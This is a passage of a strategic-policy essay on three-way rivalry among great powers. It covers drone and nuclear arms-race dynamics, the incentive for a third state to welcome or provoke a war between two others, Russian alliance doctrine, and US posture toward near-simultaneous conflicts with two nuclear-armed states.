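Two rivals may both feel safe with equal forces, but three cannot if each wants to match the other two combined. If each starts with 1,000 long-range drones, each will want 2,000, then 4,000, and so on. Even without that goal, a force built for one rival can alarm another. Long-range drones that China built to deter the United States could also reach India or Russia.

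The United States already faces this problem with nuclear weapons. Liang describes a debate over whether the country should enlarge its strategic force to cover the combined targets in Russia and China. Supporters worry about fighting both countries at once or one after the other, while opponents expect Russia and China to respond by building more weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026.

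A third state also makes victory less attractive. Suppose three states have 100 units of force each, and the first defeats the second but loses 60. The third now outnumbers the winner by 100 to 40. It may also have learned which software flaws the winner exploited and repaired them in its own systems. A large nuclear war might leave little for the third state to gain, but the winner of a non-nuclear war could still be rich but have far fewer weapons. Two states that sabotaged each other's AI projects could also let a third catch up.

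This danger could discourage the first two states from fighting, but it also gives the third a reason to welcome a war between them, and perhaps to provoke one.

Alliances can bring more countries into a conflict. The Russian Foreign Ministry's 2024 document treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by all. If a non-nuclear state attacks Russia with a nuclear state's support, Russia regards it as a joint attack. A government that supplied drones or network access to an ally could therefore become a target, although Russia has not so far attacked the nuclear powers that help Ukraine.

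The United States says that during a war with one rival, it would rely partly on nuclear weapons to deter a second from taking advantage. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review calls near-simultaneous conflict with two nuclear-armed states an "extreme circumstance", the same term it uses for the situations in which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons. A long conventional war with one rival could therefore make the United States readier to threaten another with nuclear weapons.
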